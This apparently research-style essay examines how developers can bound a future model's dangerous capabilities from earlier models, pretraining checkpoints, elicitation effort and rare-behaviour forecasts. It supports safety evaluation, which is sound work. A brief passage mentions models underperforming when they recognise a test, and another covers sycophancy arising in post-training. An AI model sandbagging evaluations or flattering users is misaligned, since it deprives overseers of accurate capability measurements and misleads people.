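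Anthropic's estimate of the speedup in progress depended heavily on where it started the new trend. The slope increased 1.9-fold if the trend began with Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within normal error.

The simplest explanation is size. Anthropic charged about five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its Opus models, which suggests a considerably larger model. A developer that jumps to a much larger model gets one large gain and then returns to its previous pace of improvement. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation, since it belonged to the smaller family.

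Others see a lasting change. METR had argued that a jump alone did not explain Anthropic's scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of those scores, which included unnamed internal models, and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.6 times the old one matched the data well. dprkay suspected that Anthropic's internal use of Mythos had sped up its later research. Anthropic attributed the original jump to human research but gave no details.

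nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a third account that involves neither size nor AI assistance. The 2024 acceleration in the overall ECI trend came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's did not speed up at that time. They did so in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. The later acceleration could therefore be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI.

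Opus 4.7's return to the old line settles little. The model came too soon to benefit much from research done with Mythos Preview, so its return can't rule out the feedback that dprkay suspects. The return does count somewhat against a general improvement in Anthropic's methods, because that should have raised Opus 4.7 too, unless Anthropic pretrained the model before the improvement.

A bound based on the eight-model line would have needed a wide margin. With the same invented discrimination of 0.1, a model that scored 5.8 points above expectations would get 19.6% on the dangerous tasks instead of the predicted 12%. That is still under the threshold, but it leaves almost no room for errors in the test itself.

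### Can gains from reinforcement learning be forecast?

Reinforcement learning would be less of a problem for a bound if developers could predict its effect as well as they predict pretraining loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They modelled the score on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

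R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

- R is the score after C units of reinforcement-learning compute.
- R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning starts.
- R_max is the ceiling that the score approaches.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain.
- s sets how steep the curve is.

They fitted the curve to the early part of a run and used it to predict the rest. They extrapolated from the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and from about the first third of a run with a larger model. In both cases the later scores stayed close to the curve. They also found that some choices of method raised the ceiling, while many others only changed how quickly the model approached it.

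The result depends on seeing enough of the curve. Suppose two runs start at 5% and have s = 1. One has a ceiling of 25% and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 45% and a midpoint of 20,000.

| GPU-hours | Score with the 25% ceiling | Score with the 45% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 23% | 38% |

After 1,000 GPU-hours, no realistic test could tell the two apart. Early in a run, the gain depends almost entirely on the ratio of the ceiling (the total possible gain) to the midpoint, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks the same as a low ceiling with an early one. A safety bound depends on the ceiling, which the early data constrain least.

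A forecast of this kind, however accurate, can't be used to set a bound before pretraining, because it requires data from the first part of B's own reinforcement-learning run. Before B exists, the developer can only run its planned reinforcement learning on model A or on smaller models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues found a higher ceiling for the larger of their two models, so A's ceiling would probably be too low for B. The developer would need a second scaling law for how the ceiling rises with pretraining, and would have to estimate it from full reinforcement-learning runs on models of different sizes.

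The amount of reinforcement learning can also grow much faster than total compute. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount fifty-fold by raising the share to half, without using more compute overall. Once the share is high, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. That would fit nostalgebraist's observation that OpenAI and Anthropic each had one acceleration and then settled into a steady, faster trend. A developer that has not yet made this shift can't estimate the resulting gain from its own history.

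The best available precaution is to give model A the post-training the developer plans for B, with the same tools and computation per answer, and test it again before starting the new run. If A's score rises from 5% to 14%, the developer has measured most of the gain that doesn't depend on scale and can extrapolate from 14%. The test could still miss gains from a method that works only on larger models, which Wei and colleagues found was true of fine-tuning on written instructions.

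## What can checkpoints taken during pretraining show?

Even with new post-training, model A is smaller than model B and uses an older recipe, so the developer still has to extrapolate from A to B. Once B's pretraining has begun, the developer can test B's own checkpoints. These share B's architecture and training data, so the developer doesn't have to assume that A and B scale in the same way. They also shorten the extrapolation, since a checkpoint from halfway through the run has already used half of the run's compute.

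But a checkpoint is an unfinished model, and developers do several things at the end of training that raise a model's scores. Testing a checkpoint without these steps underestimates what the developer, or someone who stole the weights, could get from the model with little further work.

### From saved weights to a test score

A proper test of a checkpoint has four steps.

1. Save a copy of the weights. This costs little more than storage.
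2. Finish the copy's pretraining with a short learning-rate decay. This takes roughly 5% to 20% of the copy's total training. Without it, scores can be several points too low.
3. Give the copy some post-training. Light fine-tuning costs well under 1% of the pretraining compute, while full reinforcement learning can cost far more. Without this step, a model may fail tasks only because it doesn't follow instructions.
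4. Run the tests. The main cost is time, from days to weeks. A developer who skips this step knows the loss but not the ability.

The original run can continue in the meantime. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this in production. Whenever the team needed a finished checkpoint, it branched off the main run and decayed the learning rate only on the branch.

### Why the learning rate has to fall first

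The learning rate sets how far the optimiser moves the weights in response to each batch of text. A high rate makes fast progress but keeps the weights from settling into a good solution. Developers therefore lower the rate towards the end of training, and the loss drops sharply as they do.

Many runs have used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls from early in training and reaches about a tenth of its peak by the end. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run has had only part of this decay, so its loss is higher than that of a model trained with the same compute on a schedule designed to end at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to this effect.

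The alternative is to hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only in a short final phase. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compares the two approaches. In a 210-million-parameter model, the constant rate with a short decay reached almost exactly the same loss as a well-tuned cosine schedule. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the average benchmark scores were also nearly equal (46.2 and 46.3). Lengthening the decay beyond about 20% of the run didn't help much, and in one long run a decay of 5% was nearly enough to match the cosine schedule. This approach is useful for testing because a developer can start a decay from any point in the constant phase. The resulting models differ only in how long they trained, so their scores can be compared as a trend.

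A raw checkpoint understates the finished model because its learning rate has not yet decayed. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that this decay lowered the loss by a constant 2.45% in models of up to 10 billion parameters. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it word by word. If the same figure held for model B, a raw checkpoint with all of B's compute would have a loss of 1.832 under the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, slightly worse than the finished model A's 1.827. A developer who compared the two would see no benefit from ten times the compute.

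Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, found that in ordinary language models the gain from decay varied with model size, amount of data, learning rate and batch size, so a single constant correction for the gap may not work. A correction measured on small models could be too small for B, which would lead to underestimating B's capabilities. The safe course is to run real decays on B's own checkpoints, but running many of them takes a lot of compute. When Ajroldi and colleagues branched off decays at eight intermediate points, the decay runs took about 79% of all the compute in their experiments.

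### Averaging checkpoints as a cheap substitute

Developers can get much of the benefit of decaying the learning rate, without further training, by averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints. If the weights are fluctuating around a good solution, their average should lie closer to it. *WSM* (2025) shows that this averaging is equivalent to a kind of decay. Most of the checkpoints include the updates from early in the averaging window, but only a few include the later ones, so the later updates affect the average less, as they would under a falling learning rate.

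ByteDance measured the effect in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025). Averaging checkpoints raised the HumanEval score of a 13-billion-parameter model from 31.1% to 36.6%, and that of a 100-billion-parameter model from 54.3% to 61.6%. The second gain multiplies the odds of success by 1.35, about the increase expected from a doubling of compute in the running example. In NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a model with 120 billion parameters, the best averaged checkpoint beat the latest raw checkpoint by 2 to 4 points across twelve benchmarks while the learning rate stayed constant.

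The evidence on whether averaging fully replaces a decay is mixed. ByteDance split one run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens, decayed one branch and averaged checkpoints from the other. The averages were better at first and about equal later. In the 2024 comparison of schedules, averaging cut the loss substantially, but less than a real decay did. NVIDIA found that averages could beat short decays of about 500 billion tokens, but not decays two or three times as long.

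These differences hardly matter for routine monitoring, and NVIDIA estimates that averaging can save about 16% of the pretraining compute that separate decays would take. They matter more for a capability bound, because an average that scores lower than a real decay makes the model look weaker than it is. A sensible precaution is to check a few averages against real decays and add any shortfall to the measured score.

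### Progress that appears only after fine-tuning

*No Second Run* (2026) describes the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens. The model's developers fine-tuned copies of 23 checkpoints on 6.3 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following, about 0.05% of the number used in the full run. The table shows average scores over two stretches of training when the raw model seemed to have stopped improving.

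| Pretraining tokens | Average before fine-tuning | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7 trillion | Flat, near 61 | Rose from 65.3 to 66.8 |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion | Flat, near 65 | Rose from 70.5 to 72.9 |

The two columns cover different benchmarks, so only the trends are comparable. The team did not repeat the fine-tuning with other random seeds, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints are unreliable. Still, the scores after fine-tuning rose fairly steadily over each stretch. A developer who tested only the raw checkpoints could have concluded that the model gained nothing from the last 30% of its training.

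Fine-tuning also changed which checkpoints looked best. Among the ten later checkpoints, the rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was only 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order. The team also found that a checkpoint's score on one benchmark could differ greatly between prompt formats, and that the best format changed during training. It therefore tried every available format and kept the highest score, which is also the right choice for estimating an upper limit.

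Reinforcement learning can reveal even more. For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. The checkpoint taken after 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of the problems in GSM8K before reinforcement learning and about 18% afterward. If this were a test of dangerous tasks with a threshold of 20%, a developer who checked only the raw score would miss that reinforcement learning could bring the model within about 2 percentage points of the threshold.

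For checkpoints taken between 4 and 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning failed to improve the model with some random seeds, and the 18% comes from runs that worked. A developer who tries reinforcement learning once on an early checkpoint and sees no gain has learned little. Giving the checkpoint many attempts at each problem before any reinforcement learning takes less compute and gives some indication of how well it would score afterward. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher chance of solving a problem at least once generally also scored higher after reinforcement learning.

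Light fine-tuning does not reliably show how capable a checkpoint would be after reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which checkpoints that scored better after fine-tuning produced weaker models than other checkpoints did after the same reinforcement learning. A developer who can run full post-training on only a few checkpoints shouldn't assume that the one with the best fine-tuned score has the most potential.

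### How well checkpoints predict the rest of the run

Checkpoints can also supply data for a scaling law. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected the losses of 485 published models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to them. Most of these fits used the smaller models in a family to predict the largest. The predictions were considerably better when the fit included losses from throughout each training run than when it used only losses from the end.

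This is a little surprising, since raw checkpoints understate the performance of finished models. It probably happens because a single unusual model can strongly affect a scaling law, and a fit with many points per run is steadier. Checkpoints from the very beginning of training are an exception. For the Pythia and OPT families, the error was above 15% when the fit included the first 10 billion tokens and between 4% and 10% when it did not.

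Choshen and colleagues also predicted a model's final loss from its own partial run, and could generally do so once the model had completed about a third of its training. By then, B would have used more than three times A's compute, so the forecast would come too late to replace a bound set beforehand. It would also be rather coarse, because the best error they typically obtained was 4%, while Hoffmann's constants predict that loss falls by only 2% from A to B. Choshen and colleagues ignored the learning-rate schedule, which may explain some of the error, and their measure does not separate underestimates from overestimates. Their results are useful for choosing between designs but only weakly support a bound.

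Scores on different tests improve at different stages of training. In *The Fine Line*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared checkpoints of public models with 7, 34 and 67 billion parameters. Common-sense scores rose quickly over the first 300 billion tokens and then levelled off, while scores on science questions and MMLU tended to improve later. Scores on related tests within a subject moved together. For example, the curves for MMLU and two Chinese exams had much the same shape, so a developer could use one to anticipate another. In both mathematics and common sense, models of different sizes improved at roughly the same stages.

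Coding scores changed less regularly. Four models with 7 billion parameters started with similar scores and then diverged, and one of them got worse between 200 and 300 billion tokens, probably because of its training data. For a safety test, the most important finding is that harder skills improve later. B's dangerous skills may still be improving even if its scores on easy tests have levelled off by mid-run.

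Even a correct trend is hard to see if scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this fluctuation on 30 benchmarks. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, the ARC Challenge score varied within a range of 1.7 points, although the model was barely changing. In the running example, doubling compute should raise the score on dangerous tasks from 5% to about 6.5%. Noise as large as ARC Challenge's could hide that entire rise or create a false one. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports the same problem on a grammar test, where the effects of interest were smaller than the variation between checkpoints.

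Scores fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints because the model itself is changing slightly, so adding more questions to a test does not necessarily remove this noise. Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints does reduce it. When Heineman and colleagues did this for the small models in a scaling-law fit, the forecast for a 13-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 30 benchmarks. On GSM8K, the error in forecasting the probability of correct answers fell from 7.5% to 3.9%, while the forecast for HumanEval got slightly worse. They also trained 20 copies of a small model with different random seeds or data orders, and found that the benchmarks with the noisiest checkpoint scores were also those on which the runs differed most. A developer can therefore use the checkpoints from a single run to roughly estimate how much chance affects a benchmark's scores.

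### When to test in a 100-day run

Suppose B's pretraining lasts 100 days and uses a constant 3×10^24 operations a day. Its cumulative compute reaches A's total on day 10, then doubles on days 20, 40 and 80. The last 20 days add only 25% to the day-80 total.

Suppose also that a test takes ten days, including the decay and post-training, and that the main run continues. When the result for the checkpoint of day t arrives, B's compute has grown by a factor of

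(t + 10)/t = 1 + 10/t

The table applies this to each doubling. The expected scores follow the earlier forecast of 12% for the finished model. The last column shows how many times steeper than forecast the log-odds trend would have to be for B to pass 20% before the result arrives.

| Checkpoint | Compute relative to A | Expected score | Growth during the test | Steepness needed to pass 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
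| Day 10 | 1 | 5% | 2-fold | 5.4 times |
| Day 20 | 2 | 7% | 1.5-fold | 7.6 times |
| Day 40 | 4 | 9% | 1.25-fold | 11 times |
| Day 80 | 8 | 11% | 1.13-fold | 14 times |

The risk of an unobserved jump is greatest at the start, even though the score is lowest then. B's training compute grows by the same amount each day, but early in the run that amount is a large share of the total so far. Tests should therefore be most frequent early on, with intervals that lengthen in proportion to the time elapsed. A fixed schedule, such as one test every 25 days, would include no tests between A's compute and 2.5 times A's compute, then three during the remaining fourfold increase.

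Even when the developer tests at every doubling, the delay in getting results widens the gaps. The result for day 20 arrives on day 30, and just before then the most recent result is for a model with a third of B's current compute.

Suppose the developer wants a stricter rule, under which B never has more than twice the compute of the latest version with a known result. If that version dates from day s, the next result has to arrive by day 2s. Testing takes 10 days, so the developer must take the next checkpoint by day 2s − 10. If the recipes are equally efficient, A's result is equivalent to one from B's day 10 checkpoint, and it satisfies the rule until day 20. The next checkpoint is then due by day 10, when B has no more compute than A, so no test of a more advanced checkpoint can finish in time.

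The developer can solve this with a single pause, stopping on day 20, testing for ten days and then resuming with a result that covers B until day 40. Checkpoints from training days 30 and 50 are enough for the rest of the run, because their results arrive on days 40 and 60, just as the previous ones expire. The whole run takes 110 days, and the developer can use some of the idle chips for the decay and post-training.

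The same pause on day 80 would also delay training by ten days but would prevent growth of only 13%. Late pauses are worth the delay mainly when a checkpoint scores high. If the checkpoint from day 40 scored 17% instead of 9%, B would probably pass 20% around day 65. The developer would have to stop training by then or have stronger safeguards in place.

Real runs differ from this calculation in several ways. On day 10, B has the same compute as A but about three times as many parameters and a third as much training text, an inefficient combination. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the loss formula predicts that B would not match A's loss until day 19, and with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, until day 13. This gives the developer some extra time, but B has seen only two tokens per parameter by day 10, and such formulas are unreliable at ratios that low. A more efficient training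 recipe would make B catch up sooner. If methods improved at Patel and Han's rate of 1.9-fold a year between A and B, B would pass A's effective compute on day 3 or 4, and the first test should be moved earlier to match.

The decay also takes longer as the run goes on. If it lasts a tenth as long as the training so far, it takes one day of the full cluster's time on day 10 but eight on day 80. Decays on days 10, 20, 40 and 80 would take 15 days in total, close to NVIDIA's estimate of 16% for a comparable set. Averaging checkpoints avoids this extra time and is most dependable late in training. In ByteDance's experiments, early averages that included checkpoints from too far back did worse than the raw checkpoint, because the weights were still changing quickly. A reasonable plan is to use real decays early, when they are short, and mostly averages later.

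Between full tests, faster checks can provide some warning. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses small predictors called probes to estimate a checkpoint's performance on standard benchmarks. A probe trained early in the run of Apertus, a public model, still had an accuracy score (AUROC) of 0.74 on the final checkpoint, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is too inaccurate to support a bound, but a developer might use the probe's estimates to decide whether to run the next full test sooner.

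### Gains that come after the checkpoint

A checkpoint lacks whatever the model learns later, and developers often leave their best data until the end of training. NVIDIA switched Nemotron 3 Super to mostly high-quality sources and began decaying its learning rate after 80% of the training tokens. If B followed that plan, both changes would begin on day 80, after every checkpoint in the table.

Small amounts of data added late in training can visibly change a model's benchmark scores. NVIDIA repeated the last 100 billion tokens of an earlier model's 25-trillion-token run with 0.2 billion tokens of synthetic programming problems added, and scores on three coding benchmarks rose by 1 to 2 points. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), an extra stage of training between pretraining and post-training raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software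 bugs, by about two points. The model kept its lead through a short run of reinforcement learning, but this was tested with only one seed.

Pretraining data can also change how much a model gains from later training. When Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to their small model's pretraining, reinforcement learning improved its results on competition problems by much more than it did without them. Quadrupling the model's size raised its starting score but hardly changed the gain. This suggests that a developer who adds text about a dangerous subject late in pretraining can't rely on tests from before the change, although the researchers mixed in the new text throughout the run and didn't test adding it at the end.

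A developer that has already chosen the late data can avoid part of this problem by using that data in the decay branch, so that the test covers both changes at once. Developers already use such branches to compare data mixes. The approach doesn't work for data the developer hasn't collected yet, and a short branch may not show the full effect of a long final phase.

Future post-training is harder to imitate. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examines which problems a base model learns to solve when different teams post-train it. An existing post-trained version predicted another team's gains better than any signal from the base model itself. For the two base models in the study, the typical correlations were 0.50 and 0.33, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best base-model signal. It therefore seems worth fully post-training at least one of B's checkpoints, even if doing so is expensive.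 However, the study compared versions of the same finished base model, and gains measured on a checkpoint from day 40 may not carry over to one from day 100.

Some patterns of behaviour hardly appear before post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracks how models give in to pressure from users. In some cases pretraining checkpoints gave in often, but not on the same questions as the final model. On a scale where 1 means the final pattern, the checkpoints reached at most 0.15, and post-training created most of the rest. Sycophancy is a tendency, not an ability, so this is only indirect evidence about dangerous skills. But a developer whose bound depends on a model's willingness to attempt a task, as well as its skill, would learn little about that willingness from raw checkpoints.

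## Can a test result be read as an upper limit on ability?

If model A completes 5% of the dangerous tasks, it can do at least that much, but its failures on the rest could come from a poor prompt, a missing tool, too little time or bad luck rather than a lack of ability. The same is true of every checkpoint of model B. If A could have scored 15% with better testing, any growth forecast that starts from 5% starts too low.

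Even the lower limit needs checking, because a model can pass a test without having the skill if it saw the answers during training or found a flaw in the scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that software and human reviewers look for such cheating before METR publishes a result. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A good score is therefore firm evidence of ability only on similar tasks.

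To read the score as an upper limit, the developer has to assume that its evaluators elicited the model's best performance and gave the model enough attempts to catch rare successes. It also has to assume that the test included tasks hard enough to show where the model stops succeeding.

### Getting the most out of a model

In each evaluation, METR's staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose the scaffolding and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then give the model six attempts at each task in a larger, separate set, and check whether it had enough tokens to finish.

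This effort can change a score a great deal. *No Second Run* reported large differences between prompt formats on the same checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise one checkpoint's success rate from about 2% to 18%, which multiplies the odds of success by about 11. The same multiple would take model A from 5% to 36%, three times the 12% that the developer expects of model B. The comparison is loose, since the checkpoint came from early in the training of a very small model, but it shows that weak elicitation can hide more ability than a tenfold scale-up adds.

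Fine-tuning on the task itself is a stronger check than prompting. A prompt works only if the evaluator thinks of the right wording and the model responds to it. Fine-tuning directly adjusts the weights to improve performance on the task. If A already has most of the skill, a modest number of examples should bring it out. If A still fails after substantial training, the skill is probably hard to obtain from it. Someone who stole the weights could run the same training, so fine-tuning also gives a result closer to what they would get.

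Fine-tuning may teach A something new instead of revealing what it could already do. That would overstate A's ability, which is safer for an upper limit than understating it. A bigger problem is that fine-tuning needs either correct solutions to imitate or an automatic way to score attempts, and dangerous tasks that take hours may have neither. Training can also fail by chance, as it did with some of the random seeds Bansal and colleagues used.

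The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers keep test-only versions of their models that rarely refuse requests, and may fine-tune them further on the dangerous skill. It recommends matching the effort put into drawing out the skill to what a realistic attacker could manage. Developers may add a margin for later improvements in prompts and tools, or treat a result as valid only for a limited time. Most tests also examine each model alone, but attackers could combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at details.

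A model may also underperform when it recognises a test. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist and an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning made METR more confident that its results for that model were not misleading.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose that a model with a true success rate of p fails in every one of n independent attempts. The chance of that happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

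(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit | 99% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.46% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.046% |

A hundred failures are therefore still consistent with a success rate of 3%. That is far below the developer's threshold of 20%, so this result would be enough for the running example.

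However, repeated attempts at the same few tasks are not independent. METR reports that on tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the 100 failures come from five attempts at each of 20 tasks, the developer has evidence from only 20 tasks. A cautious upper limit on the share of similar tasks the model can do is then 14%.

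Even a low success rate matters when a model is widely used. If the rate were at the 3% limit, a thousand independent attempts would produce about 30 successes. Another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one, because the limit is defined as the rate at which 100 straight failures have only a 5% chance. Where one success would be a disaster, the developer might want the chance of any success in N attempts to stay below 5%. The rate would then have to be below about 0.051/N, and showing this with 95% confidence would require about 58 × N test attempts, all of them failures. For a million attempts by users, that is about 58 million failed test attempts.

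Anthropic notes that evaluations use thousands of examples, while deployed models may process billions of queries a day. Users also try far more kinds of prompt than evaluators do, and they can share one that works. The average success rate over a set of test prompts may therefore matter less than the success rate of the best prompt anyone finds.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

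Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict that best prompt from a small sample. They replaced pass or fail with the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which evaluators can measure even when every answer they see is harmless. They took the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fitted a formula to them, which can be written as

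−log P(n) = K/n^c

- P(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds.
- n is the number of queries users will make.
- K and c are constants fitted to the sample.

This is the formula that Krajewski and colleagues used for test scores, with queries in place of compute. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 triggers the behaviour once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 tries. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has then gone from −6 to −4. Under the formula, it shrinks by the same third with each further tenfold increase in queries, which gives the forecasts in the last three rows.

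| Number of queries | Riskiest query triggers the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | once in 1,000,000 tries |
| 1,000 | once in 10,000 tries |
| 10,000 | once in about 460 tries |
| 100,000 | once in about 60 tries |
| 1,000,000 | once in about 15 tries |

An evaluator who gave each of the first 1,000 queries a single try would almost certainly see nothing.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across all queries:

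1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for the individual queries. This total can be high even if no single query is risky. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

The team tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, including smaller samples, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If these figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, but an upper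 bound with 99% confidence should be too low no more than 1% of the time.

The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to what they learn. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a problem that remains even when the source is the same. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion real prompts would include about a hundred. If the rare prompts differ in kind from the common ones, even the riskiest prompts in the test provide little information about them, and no formula fitted to the test results can recover the missing information.

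Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts labelled toxic in a public dataset. The behaviour they forecast was starting a response with an offensive word. They used samples of 44 prompts and repeated each forecast 200 times, drawing a new sample each time. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some number of prompts. At the worst number for each model, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were no more accurate for larger models. Within one family, the true probability was 55 times the forecast for the smallest model, 5 times for the next and 246 times for the largest.

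A sample of 44 is very small, which probably explains part of the shortfall. A separate check on one small model forecast a similar measure for ten times as many prompts as were in the sample. The average forecast was too low when the sample had 1,000 prompts and too high when it had 5,000 or 25,000. The study covers only the first word of a response. Still, the forecasts in the main experiment were mostly too low, which is the dangerous direction, and a developer would not have known the size of the errors without the larger set of prompts.

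Evaluators can also search for rare outputs directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares searching for inputs that produce them with extrapolating from a small model's internal activity. Pernice and Aranguri estimated how often a 4-billion-parameter model misbehaves by using a less safety-trained variant of it. This took a thirtieth of the samples that plain repetition would need. Both approaches are promising for behaviour that a model can produce but usually doesn't. None of this work tests whether the methods can forecast rare successes on long, difficult tasks, where the model may lack the skill altogether.

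### Tests that run out of range

A test can also be too easy to give an upper limit, as METR's time horizon shows. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that to locate the crossing point. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the data.

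According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's task set has far fewer very long tasks than short or medium ones. In 2026 the leading models became too capable for it to measure well.

| Model | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
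| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first row comes from METR (2026) and the second from Cotra. The third comes from tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first*, which adds that only five of METR's 228 tasks were at the long end of the range. When METR published the result for Mythos Preview in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. METR could therefore no longer reliably measure the ability of Mythos Preview, the model that had jumped above Anthropic's trend.

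With so few long tasks, wide intervals are unavoidable. If a model completes four of five, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Even completing all five is compatible with a true rate of 55%. A developer with a 40-hour horizon as its threshold could not have ruled out that Mythos Preview had passed it.

The task lengths are uncertain too. Cotra notes that the times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in the lengths could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. This error doesn't undermine a safety bound, because the uncorrected figure overstates the model's ability. A horizon also applies only to the kinds of task tested, which are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons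 to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a limit measured on software tasks can't be applied to laboratory work.

METR has since built harder tests. The title of its November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgment. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

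These low scores may reflect real limits, but this is hard to verify. When experts have to judge each answer, evaluators can judge only a few attempts and have no automatic score to use in fine-tuning. The strongest check on a failure is therefore least available on the tasks where the best models still fail. Longer tasks with checkable answers let a test measure higher ability again, but only until the next models complete most of those as well.

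### Scales without equal steps

A developer who has a sound upper limit for model A still needs a scale on which to extend it. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no available measure of AI ability is an interval scale, meaning one on which every unit represents the same amount. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, but a test score isn't, because going from 5% to 10% may take a much larger or smaller improvement than going from 50% to 55%.

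Combining many tests doesn't solve this. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that success on every benchmark follows the same kind of S-shaped curve. With one such curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves could fit the results about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis considers that a fairly minor problem. A more serious one is that researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a trend in the index partly reflects which tests they chose to build. Lewis suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the index and METR's time horizon could come from a shared flaw in measurement.

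Time horizons are measured in hours, but equal steps in hours need not be equal steps in ability. If they were, Opus 4.6 would have gained more over Opus 4.5 than all earlier models combined. METR instead tracks doublings, treating each one as an equal step in ability. Fithian (2026) tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

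The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Over the 20 months between A and B, a doubling time of 109 days implies 48-fold growth, while 89 days implies 114-fold growth.

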